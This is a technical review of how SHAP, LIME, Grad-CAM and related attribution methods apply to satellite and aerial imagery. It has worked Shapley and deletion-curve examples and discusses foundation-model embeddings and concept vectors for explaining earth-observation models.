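# Using SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM on Satellite and Aerial Imagery: What Transfers and What Needs Adapting

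## Overhead images and the main attribution methods

Remote sensing means measuring the Earth's surface from a distance, usually with instruments on satellites, aircraft or drones. Machine-learning models use those measurements to map land cover and floods, count buildings and estimate crop yield. Many of these models are neural networks with millions of parameters, and someone who gets the answer "cropland" cannot tell from the parameters why the model gave it. Attribution methods partly explain an output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For an image, the scores form an attribution map, usually drawn as a heatmap over the scene.

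The best-known attribution methods are SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. Their inventors designed them for photographs, text and tables, and most remote sensing studies have applied them unchanged. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested five attribution methods on overhead scenes and warn that applying them unchanged may not be suitable.

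### What an overhead image records

Most optical satellites measure reflected sunlight. Once the provider has corrected the data, each pixel holds one reflectance value per band: the fraction of the incoming light, in that range of wavelengths, that the surface sends back. Materials differ in reflectance from band to band, and these differences carry much of the information. Healthy leaves absorb most red light and reflect around half of the near-infrared light. Clear water absorbs nearly all near-infrared and short-wave infrared light. Leaves and soils turn darker in the short-wave infrared as they get wetter. Analysts often condense two bands into an index, most commonly the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI):

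$$\text{NDVI}=\frac{\text{near-infrared}-\text{red}}{\text{near-infrared}+\text{red}}$$

A crop in full leaf, with a near-infrared reflectance of 0.45 and a red reflectance of 0.05, has an NDVI of 0.8. Bare soil, with reflectances of 0.30 and 0.20, has an NDVI of 0.2.

Many studies use images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose camera records 13 bands at three pixel sizes.

| Pixel size | Bands, with centre wavelength in nanometres |
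|---|---|
| 10 m | B2 blue (490), B3 green (560), B4 red (665), B8 near-infrared (842) |
| 20 m | B5, B6 and B7 red edge (705, 740, 783), B8A narrow near-infrared (865), B11 and B12 short-wave infrared (1610, 2190) |
| 60 m | B1 coastal aerosol (443), B9 water vapour (945), B10 cirrus cloud (1375) |

Pixel size, or ground resolution, limits what a model can use as evidence. At 10 metres per pixel, a football pitch fills about 70 Sentinel-2 pixels, and a car fills a small part of one. Aerial photographs with pixels of 10 to 30 centimetres show cars and single tree crowns, but they usually have only three or four bands. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of explainable AI in remote sensing, notes that one image can cover thousands of square kilometres. Researchers therefore cut images into tiles before training. A tile of 120 by 120 pixels at 10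 metres covers 1.44 square kilometres.

Hyperspectral instruments record a hundred or more narrow, adjoining bands. NASA's airborne AVIRIS sensor has 224, each about 10 nanometres wide, and neighbouring bands often hold nearly the same values. Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses and records the strength of the echo, so it works at night and through cloud. The channels of a radar image are polarizations rather than colours. Each polarization describes the orientations of the waves sent and received, as in the VV and VH channels of the Sentinel-1 satellites. Radar images also contain speckle, a grainy pattern caused by interference between echoes, and their shadows point away from the sensor wherever the sun is.

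Satellites return to the same place on a schedule, so the images of each place form a time series. A pair of Sentinel-2 satellites passes over every point on land about every five days, producing about 70 images a year, many of them partly covered by cloud. The dates matter because two crops that look alike in June may have greened up months apart. An input can therefore have four dimensions: date, row, column and band.

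Researchers regularly use all these kinds of data, often together. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, reviewed 137 studies of floods, wildfires, droughts and other climate hazards. Multispectral images appeared in 70 of them, elevation models or other static maps in 54, radar in 46, very-high-resolution optical images in 28 and thermal images in 21.

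*Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (Taskin, Aptoula and Ertürk, 2023) organizes its survey of the field by application. Four kinds of model output cover most cases. Scene classification gives a whole tile one label, or several if it contains, say, forest, water and pasture. Segmentation gives every pixel a class. Detection draws boxes around objects such as ships or aircraft. Regression returns a number, such as the wheat yield of a field. Most attribution methods were developed for single-label classification.

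### Scores from removing parts of the input

In the formulas below, $x$ is an image with $H$ rows, $W$ columns and $C$ bands, and $f_c(x)$ is the model's output for class $c$. Most methods also need replacement values for whatever they remove. Papers often call these values the baseline.

Occlusion is the simplest method. A square patch slides over the image, and at each position $\Omega$ the pixels under the patch take a replacement value $\alpha$. The model runs again on the altered image, $x_{\Omega\leftarrow\alpha}$, and the drop in its output becomes the score of that patch. If patches overlap, each pixel gets the average over all the patches that covered it:

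$$\phi(j,k)=\frac{1}{n_{jk}}\sum_{\Omega\ni(j,k)}\big[f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\Omega\leftarrow\alpha})\big]$$

Here $n_{jk}$ is the number of patches that covered pixel $(j,k)$. If a patch lowers the output for "forest" from 0.90 to 0.60, it scores 0.30. The model runs once per patch position, so a 20 by 20 pixel patch on a 120 by 120 pixel tile takes 36 runs if it moves 20 pixels at a time and 121 if it moves 10. On Sentinel-2's 10-metre bands, that patch hides four hectares of ground.

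LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many parts at once and at random. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way of approximating any model, close to one input, by a linear formula that a person can read. A segmentation algorithm first splits the image into $M$ superpixels. A random string $z$ of $M$ zeros and ones then fixes which superpixels keep their pixels and which take the replacement value, and the model runs on the resulting image $x_z$. After many such runs a regression finds the linear function $g(z)=w_0+\sum_m w_m z_m$ that best reproduces the model's outputs:

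$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big[f_c(x_z)-g(z)\big]^2+R(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,x_z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The weight $\pi_x$ makes an altered image count for more the closer it is to the original. Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is a width that the user sets. The term $R(g)$ keeps the formula short. In the original version, it allows at most $K$ superpixels. Lasso regression selects them, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights. The weight $w_m$ is the score of superpixel $m$. In 2016, explaining one prediction from Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

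Two details of LIME matter for overhead images. First, the method does not fix the value that replaces a hidden superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues use grey, Klotz and colleagues allow any constant per band, and other accounts use an average of neighbouring pixels. Second, superpixels cannot express some kinds of evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The evidence is a tint over the whole picture, so no list of regions to keep or drop can convey it. A land-cover model that relies on the ratio between two bands everywhere in a tile is hard to explain for the same reason.

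### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For a model, the players are parts of the input, such as bands or regions, and the winnings are the change in the output. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the players in the set $S$ keep their true values and the rest take replacement values. The score of player $i$, with $F$ the set of all players, is

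$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction looks forbidding, but the formula only averages what player $i$ adds over every order in which the players could arrive.

Take an invented model that scores a pixel for "irrigated cropland" from three bands: red, near-infrared (NIR) and short-wave infrared (SWIR). With all three bands replaced it outputs 0.10. With one true band it outputs 0.16 (red), 0.58 (NIR) or 0.46 (SWIR). With two it outputs 0.70 (red and NIR), 0.58 (red and SWIR) or 0.64 (NIR and SWIR), and with all three 0.88. Three players can arrive in six orders:

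| Order of arrival | Red adds | NIR adds | SWIR adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, NIR, SWIR | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| red, SWIR, NIR | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| NIR, red, SWIR | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| NIR, SWIR, red | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| SWIR, red, NIR | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| SWIR, NIR, red | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The three values add up to 0.78, exactly the distance from 0.10 to 0.88. The formula gives the same result directly: for red, $\tfrac13(0.06)+\tfrac16(0.12)+\tfrac16(0.12)+\tfrac13(0.24)=0.14$.

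The two infrared bands overlap in this example. Alone they add 0.48 and 0.36, but together only 0.54. Because of this overlap, the ranking of the bands depends on the method. Removing one band at a time from the complete input, as occlusion does with patches, gives NIR 0.30, red 0.24 and SWIR 0.18, so red ranks above SWIR. The Shapley values put SWIR well above red, because SWIR contributes a great deal whenever NIR is missing. Both rankings are computed correctly, but removal from the complete input measures what the model loses when the other bands can still compensate, while a Shapley value also counts what a band adds to incomplete inputs.

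Exact Shapley values are affordable only for a few players. Three players need 8 runs of the model and the 13 bands of Sentinel-2 need 8,192, but 100 superpixels would need more than $10^{30}$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, dealt with this in the framework they named SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They start from explanations that split an output into a sum,

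$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

and show that only one such split has three properties. The scores must add up to the output (local accuracy). An absent feature must score zero (missingness). And if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present, the feature's score must not fall (consistency). The one split that satisfies all three uses Shapley values. LIME, with its hand-picked weights, does not in general satisfy them.

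The theorem does not define what it means to remove a feature. SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the model's average output over inputs that share the known features, $v(S)=E[f(z)\mid z_S]$. This average is usually hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee offer two simplifications. If we assume that features are independent, we can fill in the removed features with values from other samples, regardless of the features that remain. If we also assume that the model is linear, we can fill them in with their mean values and run the model once. Independence is a strong assumption for correlated spectral bands.

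Their Kernel SHAP then estimates all the scores at once by a regression like LIME's, but with a weight that depends only on how many of the $M$ players are present:

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

With 13 bands, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 1/13 to an input that keeps the true values of one band and 1/6006 to an input that keeps those of six. Nearly empty and nearly complete inputs get the most weight because they isolate the effect of a single band. LIME's kernel favours only the nearly complete ones. Tree SHAP is a faster version for ensembles of decision trees, and Deep SHAP is a faster version for neural networks.

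### Scores from gradients and backward passes

The remaining methods use the network's internals. The obvious starting point is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes. The gradient can mislead where the output has levelled off. For example, if an output rises by 3 for each unit of near-infrared reflectance up to 0.3 and then stays at 0.9, the gradient for a pixel at 0.45 is zero, although near-infrared reflectance produced the whole output.

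Integrated Gradients solves this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a replacement image $x'$ to the real one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it with the formula

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

For the pixel above, with a replacement value of zero, the gradient is 3 over the first two thirds of the path and zero afterwards, so the score is $0.45\times3\times\tfrac23=0.9$. The scores of all inputs always sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$. In practice a sum over steps replaces the integral, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. Because of the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, an input that equals its replacement value scores zero, however much the model relies on it.

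DeepLIFT gets a similar result from one backward pass. The network runs on both $x$ and $x'$, and the method records how much each neuron $s$ contributes to the difference in each neuron $t$ of the next layer, $\Delta z_{st}$. The difference in output, $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, then travels back layer by layer, and each neuron passes its share $r_t$ to the neurons below in proportion to their contributions:

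$$r_s=\sum_t\frac{\Delta z_{st}}{\sum_{s'}\Delta z_{s't}}\,r_t$$

If a neuron has an attribution of 0.8 and two neurons below it contributed 3 and 1 to its change, they receive attributions of 0.6 and 0.2. Deep SHAP uses the same method, with the average input as $x'$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes relevance by the same rule, but it uses the plain contributions $z_{st}$ instead of the differences and starts from the output $f_c(x)$ itself. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Lundberg and Lee, following DeepLIFT's inventors, point out that LRP amounts to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero, so it does use a replacement value, but one the user cannot choose. Later variants change the propagation rule for different kinds of layer.

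Grad-CAM stops earlier on the way back. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and store the results as a stack of feature maps $A^p$, one per filter. The method takes the gradient of the class score $Y^c$ with respect to the maps of the final convolutional layer, averages it over the $Z$ positions in each map to get one weight per map, and adds up the weighted maps:

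$$w_p=\frac1Z\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^p_{jk}},\qquad L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_p w_pA^p\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. Software then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the input, which hides how coarse it is. A common network such as ResNet-50 reduces an image's width and height about 32-fold, so a tile of 120 by 120 pixels becomes a grid of 4 by 4 cells, each 300 metres wide on the ground at Sentinel-2's finest resolution. Grad-CAM also scores locations but not spectral bands. Each feature map gets a single weight for the whole image, so several objects in one scene share it, which causes trouble in crowded scenes.

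### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution map can look sensible and still misstate what the model relies on. One common check changes inputs in order of their attribution scores and measures the model's output at each step. A deletion curve plots the output as the inputs of the intact image are replaced, from highest-scoring to lowest. An insertion curve starts with an image of replacement values and plots the output as the true inputs are restored in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output drops early during deletion, which gives a small area under the curve, and recovers early during insertion, which gives a large one.

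In the three-band example, the Shapley ranking is NIR, SWIR, red. Deleting the bands in that order takes the output through 0.88, 0.58, 0.16 and 0.10. The area under this curve is 0.41, with straight lines between the points and a total width of 1. Removing each band on its own gives the ranking NIR, red, SWIR. Deleting in that order takes the output through 0.88, 0.58, 0.46 and 0.10, with an area of 0.51. A smaller area is better for deletion, so the Shapley ranking does better on that test. A larger area is better for insertion, and there the Shapley ranking does worse, with 0.57 against 0.59. With redundant inputs, the deletion and insertion curves can favor different rankings, even on a problem with three inputs and no noise.

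Studies usually remove the most relevant inputs first. Some also remove the least relevant first, in which case a good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible and a larger area is better. This produces the same altered images as insertion, in reverse order, so its area in the example is again 0.57. Studies can also track accuracy over a whole test set instead of a single output. Höhl and colleagues describe a land-cover study that measured how fast accuracy fell as the most relevant inputs were removed. In every variant, the altered images contain replacement values, and a model may react to those values themselves, apart from any loss of information.

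### What the methods carry over from photographs

Occlusion and LIME work best when a small region holds evidence found nowhere else in the image. Photographs usually have a subject, such as a dog on a lawn, and covering the dog's head lowers the output for "dog". Land cover tends to fill the tile, so a patch over one corner of a wheat field leaves the rest of the field in view. Klotz and colleagues even state that background content does not exist in remote sensing scenes.

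The three channels of a photograph measure brightness in neighbouring parts of the visible spectrum, so adding up the attribution scores over the channels to draw one heatmap loses little information. The same is true when LIME switches off all the channels of a superpixel together. In a Sentinel-2 tile, either approach merges red, which tracks chlorophyll, with short-wave infrared, which tracks water, and the map no longer shows which of them the model used.

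Satellite images of a place can form a time series, but none of the formulas above accounts for dates. A user can flatten the series into a list of inputs and score each one, but the formulas then treat 5 May and 10 May as no more closely related than 5 May and 5 November. Höhl and colleagues observe that most explanation methods do not explicitly consider temporal dependencies, and that this makes some of them unreliable on time series.

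The standard advice for image classifiers is to use a black image as the baseline in Integrated Gradients, and many remote sensing studies likewise set removed pixels to zero. Black is familiar in photographs, as in shadows or at night, but zero near-infrared reflectance is rare on land, and a zero in a thermal band has no physical meaning. A removed pixel may therefore be an out-of-distribution input, for which the model's output is unreliable.

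### How common the methods are, and how rarely anyone tests them

Höhl and colleagues provide the fullest count, covering 207 papers. They searched three literature databases for work published from January 2017 to October 2023, screened 964 papers, kept 147, and added 60 from their own libraries. Local approximation methods, chiefly SHAP and to a lesser extent LIME, appeared in 94 papers. Backpropagation methods, chiefly Grad-CAM and its relatives, appeared in 72, and perturbation methods such as occlusion in 56. More than 65 per cent of the papers in the SHAP and LIME group did not compare the results with any other kind of method, and many did not include a reason for the choice.

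Most of the papers using SHAP applied it to a random forest or a similar ensemble of trees, working on a table of features such as slope, rainfall and vegetation index. Far fewer applied it to a network that takes in whole images. SHAP's record on tables is therefore little evidence of how well it works in the harder case, where the players are pixels, bands and regions.

The review found no explanation methods adapted for remote sensing before 2021. Most of the adaptations it found modify Grad-CAM, and half came from the last year it covered.

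Few studies test their explanations. Höhl and colleagues identified 15 that used quantitative metrics, while Klotz and colleagues, citing the same review, put the number at 16. Either way, more than 90 per cent of the papers relied on what the review calls anecdotal evidence, meaning a few maps that looked right to the people who made them. A map that looks right is plausible, in that it agrees with what experts expect, but this is weak evidence that it is faithful to what the model does. If a model classifies cropland by some quirk of the sensor, a faithful map should look implausible, and researchers may be tempted to discard it as a bad explanation. Höhl and colleagues also report finding no quantitative evaluation of any local approximation method, a group that includes LIME and SHAP. Their own summary does include a land-cover comparison that scored LIME, but the collection has no metric-based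 test of SHAP, the most popular method in the field. In the only user study, five crop-modelling experts judged SHAP scores.

Only a minority of machine-learning studies in remote sensing explain their models. Höhl and colleagues estimated that machine-learning papers in the field outnumbered those on explainability by a factor of about 70. The share was higher among the climate-hazard studies that Farajpoor and Narimani coded in November 2026, where 27 of 137 (19.7 per cent) reported an explainability method. The two figures don't establish a trend, because the first comes from keyword searches across all of remote sensing and the second from reading the full text of climate-hazard studies alone. The 27 also include every study that reported a method, whether or not the researchers had checked that the explanation was faithful.

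## Choosing which output to explain and which inputs to score

Every attribution formula divides one number, $f_c(x)$, among parts of the input, and the user has to choose the number and the parts. With a photograph classifier, the user can simply divide the winning class's score among regions of the picture. The choices are harder with overhead imagery, where a model may attach three labels to a tile, assign a class to each of 14,400 pixels or predict a crop yield, and its input may vary by band, date and sensor as well as by location.

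### Reducing the output to one number

A multi-label model computes a separate output for each label, so each label needs its own attribution map. If you explain the sum of the outputs instead, positive and negative contributions can cancel. For example, a lakeside strip that adds 0.2 to "water" and takes 0.2 from "pasture" scores zero for the sum, although the model relies on it for both labels. Averaging scores over classes can also hide differences between them. *Illusion of Explainability* (2026) compares three attribution methods on a satellite model of seven crop classes. On average, all three give high scores to the near-infrared, red-edge and short-wave infrared bands, but the top bands for individual crops vary by crop and by method.

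A segmentation model outputs a logit, its raw score before any conversion to a probability, for every class at every pixel. To get one number, the user picks a set of pixels $M$ and averages the logit $z_c$ of one class over it:

$$f_c(x)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(j,k)\in M}z_c(j,k)$$

Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, explain a burn-scar model this way, with $M$ set to the pixels that really burned. This choice suits the question of what the model relies on where there is a scar. The true mask leaves out false alarms, so to find out why a model marked dark soil as burned, the user has to set $M$ to those wrongly marked pixels instead.

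In both cases $M$ must stay the same while the method alters the image. Suppose an alteration cuts the logit from 4 to −2 in half of the mask and leaves the other half at 4. The average over the fixed mask drops from 4 to 1. If the user redraws the mask around the pixels that still count as burned, the average stays at 4 and the alteration seems to have no effect.

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with coordinates and a class score, and users typically explain the class score of one box. The list can change when the explanation method alters the image, so the user takes the class score of the new box that overlaps the original most, or zero if no box overlaps it. Grad-CAM also has variants for masks and boxes.

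In regression, the output to explain is the predicted quantity itself, and the scores have the same units. If a model predicts 7.2 tonnes of wheat per hectare and its output on the replacement values is 5.0, the Shapley values add up to 2.2 tonnes per hectare. Many models predict a transformed quantity, and their scores are then in the transformed units. *Towards the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2025), which applies Integrated Gradients to simulated spectra of Earth-like planets, reports its scores this way. For a model that predicts the natural logarithm of yield, a score of 0.18 means that the input multiplies the predicted yield by $e^{0.18}$, or about 1.2.

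### Why a probability can hide what a logit shows

Multi-label classifiers usually turn a logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If a model gives "forest" a logit of 8 (a probability of 0.9997) and replacing the near-infrared band cuts the logit to 5, the probability only drops to 0.9933. In a tile where the logit starts at 1, the same cut of 3 takes the probability from 0.73 to 0.12. An occlusion map computed on probabilities is therefore almost blank for the confident tile, even though the band affects the logit equally in both tiles.

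Explaining a sigmoid probability instead of its logit does more harm with some methods than with others. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$, which is constant across the image, so Grad-CAM maps for the two outputs differ only in scale. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values compare outputs on heavily altered images, and the sigmoid is nonlinear over that range, so their rankings can change.

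Single-label classifiers use the softmax function, which makes the class probabilities sum to 1, so a class's logit can change while its probability stays the same. Suppose a tile has logits of 6 for forest and 2 for pasture, and no other class is plausible. If replacing a band lowers both logits by 2, the forest probability stays at 0.98 because the difference between the logits is still 4. That difference is the better output to explain when the question is why the model chose forest rather than pasture. Ma and colleagues use the target-class logit both to compute scores and to draw deletion curves. Using the same output for both matters because a ranking computed for one output can look poor on a test that tracks another.

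### Units that can receive a score

A tile of 120 by 120 pixels with 10 bands holds 144,000 values, and a user can group them in several ways. The table's counts for dates and sensors assume a series of 12 images and a model that combines Sentinel-1 with Sentinel-2.

| Unit | Number of units | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel, all bands together | 14,400 | Which exact spots matter? |
| Superpixel | chosen by the user, often 50 to 100 | Which stretch of similar ground matters? |
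| Grid cell of 20 by 20 pixels | 36 | Which part of the tile matters? |
| Band over the whole tile | 10 | Which wavelengths matter? |
| Band within a grid cell | 360 | Which wavelengths matter where? |
| Date | 12 | When does the evidence appear? |
| Sensor | 2 | Does the model need radar, optical images or both? |

The number of coalitions needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with every added unit. Ten whole bands have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ coalitions, which a model that processes 100 tiles a second can evaluate in about ten seconds. The 36 grid cells have 69 billion, which would take the same model about 22 years. With all 144,000 values as separate units, the number of coalitions has more than 43,000 digits.

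Sampling makes the larger problems feasible. To score bands within grid cells, Ma and colleagues try ten random orders of the bands in each cell while keeping the rest of the image intact. On Sentinel-2 tiles with 13 bands and an 8 by 8 grid, that takes about 8,000 model runs, against more than 500,000 for every combination of bands in every cell. Gradient methods don't need to test combinations. Integrated Gradients scores all 144,000 values in at most a few hundred backward passes, and the user can then add up the scores by band or by region.

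Adding up Shapley values is less safe, because a unit's score depends on how the user grouped the others. In the three-band example above, red scored 0.14 and the two infrared bands together scored 0.64. If the two infrared bands form a single player instead, red scores 0.15 and infrared 0.63. Both splits are exact, and the gap between them is small here but grows with the strength of the interactions.

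Single-pixel scores are tiny and noisy on homogeneous land, where neighbouring pixels carry the same information. A whole band can get a low score even if it decides the class along a narrow river. The table also leaves out the image's date and coordinates, which many recent models take as inputs alongside the pixels. If a model uses latitude to tell maize from sorghum, a map over pixels and bands cannot show it.

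### Encoders that work on patches

Many of these recent models build on a geospatial foundation model, a large network trained on an archive of mostly unlabelled imagery. This network is an encoder $E$ that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A user with a few hundred labels then trains a small model $h$, the head, on the embeddings, and the full prediction is $f(x)=h(E(x))$.

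Most of the encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and convert each patch into one vector, called a token. A method that scores tokens can't show detail finer than one patch. With 16-pixel patches, a tile of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a grid of 8 by 8 tokens. Each token covers 160 by 160 metres at 10 metres per pixel, or 480 by 480 metres at the 30-metre resolution of the Prithvi model from IBM and NASA. Each token also combines all the bands in its patch, so its score doesn't show which wavelengths mattered.

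Published embeddings differ in resolution for the same reason. *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026) lists 10 metres for AlphaEarth and AnySat and 160 metres for TerraMind. Some researchers add a convolutional network to recover the lost detail. In *Clay-CNN Hybrids* (2026), the pretrained encoder Clay did worse than an ordinary U-Net at outlining landslides, but it improved results when used only to supply context to a convolutional network. The study presents its Grad-CAM maps as a sign that Clay contributes knowledge of terrain. This is weak evidence, because a heatmap shows where the combined model found support for its prediction but not what kind of support it was.

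Grad-CAM needs care on transformers. The usual adaptation, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes it, treats the tokens as positions in a feature map. The main alternative is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares the two on a small transformer that classifies images of semiconductor wafers. Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.492 (lower is better), no better than the 0.480 of a random ranking, while rollout had 0.221. This result is a reason to test Grad-CAM on a geospatial transformer, but it doesn't prove that Grad-CAM fails there. Plain rollout also gives the same map for every label, so it suits multi-label scenes poorly unless a variant adds class gradients.

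### SHAP scores over embedding dimensions

Many users never run an encoder. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards downloading ready-made embeddings, each of which summarizes a location, an image patch or a single pixel. Google publishes one such dataset, made with its AlphaEarth Foundations model. It holds 64 numbers, named A00 to A63, for each 10-metre pixel of land in each year from 2017 to 2024.

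SHAP can easily score each dimension of an AlphaEarth embedding for a head trained on those embeddings, but the scores don't correspond to a particular wavelength, date or place. The encoder blends optical and radar measurements, and each value summarizes a year. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) point out in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that a pixel's embedding also depends on the pixels around it. Google warns in its documentation that the 64 axes "are not independently interpretable".

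Researchers still compute such scores. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues, 2026) maps crops and irrigation in Morocco using more than 10,000 surveyed fields. SHAP ranked embedding dimensions A56, A54 and A52 highest for crops, and A13, A47 and A35 highest for irrigation. The tree model's built-in importance scores gave a similar order, which the team took as a sign that the drivers are stable. The agreement shows that both methods describe the trees consistently, but it doesn't show what A56 measures.

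The team then trained simple models, called probes, to reconstruct known quantities from all 64 embedding dimensions. The probes recovered yearly averages of vegetation, moisture and radar variables with a median $R^2$ of about 0.90, where 1 is perfect, but the date of the yearly peak with only 0.20. A head that uses these embeddings therefore has little information about when a crop peaked, and no attribution method can find evidence that the encoder discarded. Some single dimensions correlated with physical variables, such as A49 with NDVI (0.73) and A38 with a moisture index (−0.72). But none of the four dimensions that the study's abstract lists for such correlations is among the top three for crops or for irrigation.

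*From Landslide Conditioning Factors to Satellite Embeddings* (2026) ranked the 64 dimensions by mean absolute SHAP value in Nantou (Taiwan), Hong Kong and Emilia-Romagna (Italy). Dimensions 15, 17 and 48 made the top 15 in all three regions. Three random rankings would share that many in about 4 per cent of cases, so the overlap is probably not due to chance, but most of the other leading dimensions changed from region to region. The study cautions that the dimensions are learned features, not direct observations.

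The rankings are hard to use because the embedding dimensions overlap and each one mixes several meanings. In the landslide regions, 13 to 15 combinations of dimensions accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, and *NeurEO* (2026) estimates an effective dimensionality below 10 for locations in the United Kingdom. Because of this overlap, SHAP splits the credit for one piece of evidence among several dimensions. Benson and colleagues compared AlphaEarth's dimensions with 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water and cropland, and found that the median dimension matched 12 of the groups.

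Benson and colleagues tried to separate the meanings with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. 88 per cent of the features matched at most one concept group, but most matched none. A version with random, untrained output directions had equally narrow features, so the narrowness comes from allowing only a few features at a time, not from anything the network learned about land. Training made the reconstructed embeddings much more accurate. Scoring these features instead of A00 to A63 would give a cleaner list, but most entries would still have no name.

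The simplest remedy may be to skip embeddings. In Morocco, the best model classified crops with 94.4 per cent accuracy from a time series of reflectances and 90.2 per cent from embeddings. Using reflectances took more computing time (4,846 seconds against 277), but SHAP could then have scored individual bands and months.

### Attribution through the encoder

If the encoder is available, a user can score its inputs rather than its outputs. For Shapley values over bands, the value of a coalition becomes

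$$v(S)=h\big(E(x_S)\big)$$

The method replaces the missing bands in the original image, runs the encoder on the result and passes the new embedding to the head. Gradient methods apply the chain rule through both the head and the encoder. The scores then apply to bands, places and dates rather than to embedding dimensions. Each altered image requires a full encoder run, whereas scoring the embedding requires running only the small head.

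This route depends on access to the encoder. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) notes that AlphaEarth's model is closed, while that of Tessera, a rival set of embeddings from the University of Cambridge, is open. Tessera computes each pixel's embedding from that pixel's own time series, so its encoder can only provide evidence about bands and dates. Any influence from neighbouring pixels must come from the head. For AlphaEarth, the surrounding pixels would need scores as well.

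Asterisk Labs provides a partial workaround with BetaEarth, an open imitation of AlphaEarth that takes Sentinel images and elevation data. Its embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the originals (an angle of roughly 30 degrees) and keep 97 per cent of their accuracy on land cover. Band scores computed through BetaEarth explain BetaEarth itself, and are a reasonable guess about AlphaEarth only where a head gives the same answer on both sets of embeddings.

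Location encoders compute embeddings from coordinates alone, so there are no image bands to score. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) instead explains these embeddings by breaking them into learned concepts, text descriptions and visual features.

### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction in embedding space along which some understandable property increases. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the standard method, which is to collect examples that show the concept, such as irrigated fields, along with random examples, and train a linear classifier to tell their embeddings apart. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. TCAV, the best-known method built on it, nudges the embeddings of a class's images along the vector and counts how often the class score rises. *α-TCAV*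 (2026) attributes much of the instability of these counts to recording each image as only a rise or a fall, which a tiny change in the vector can flip.

Finding examples is harder for satellite images. Leaf water content has to be measured in the field or laboratory, and in real forests it rarely varies independently of other factors. A classifier trained on wet and dry stands may therefore distinguish them by tree species instead of water content.

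### PiCo: concept vectors from simulated scenes

*PiCo* (She, Blake and colleagues, October 2026) solves the problem with simulation. The team built ten three-dimensional forest scenes from game-engine assets and used a radiative transfer model, which traces how light scatters among leaves and soil, to render 21,000 images like those of Sentinel-2. Because they set up the scenes, they know the true value of seven concepts in every image. Three describe leaves (chlorophyll, water and dry matter) and four describe structure (canopy height, canopy density, fractional vegetation cover, and leaf area index, the leaf area per unit of ground).

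For each concept $k$, ridge regression predicts the known value from the embedding $e$ of the simulated image, with weights $w_k$. The concept vector is $v_k=w_k/\lVert w_k\rVert$. The embedding of a real image then gets a coordinate on each concept,

$$\Phi_k(e)=\frac{v_k^{\top}e-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections over the training images of the real task. A new classifier predicts the classes from the seven coordinates alone, and SHAP scores the concepts. With seven players, the team could evaluate all 128 coalitions, filling in missing concepts with values from other training images. The output is a class probability, because the classifier votes among the nearest training examples and has no logit.

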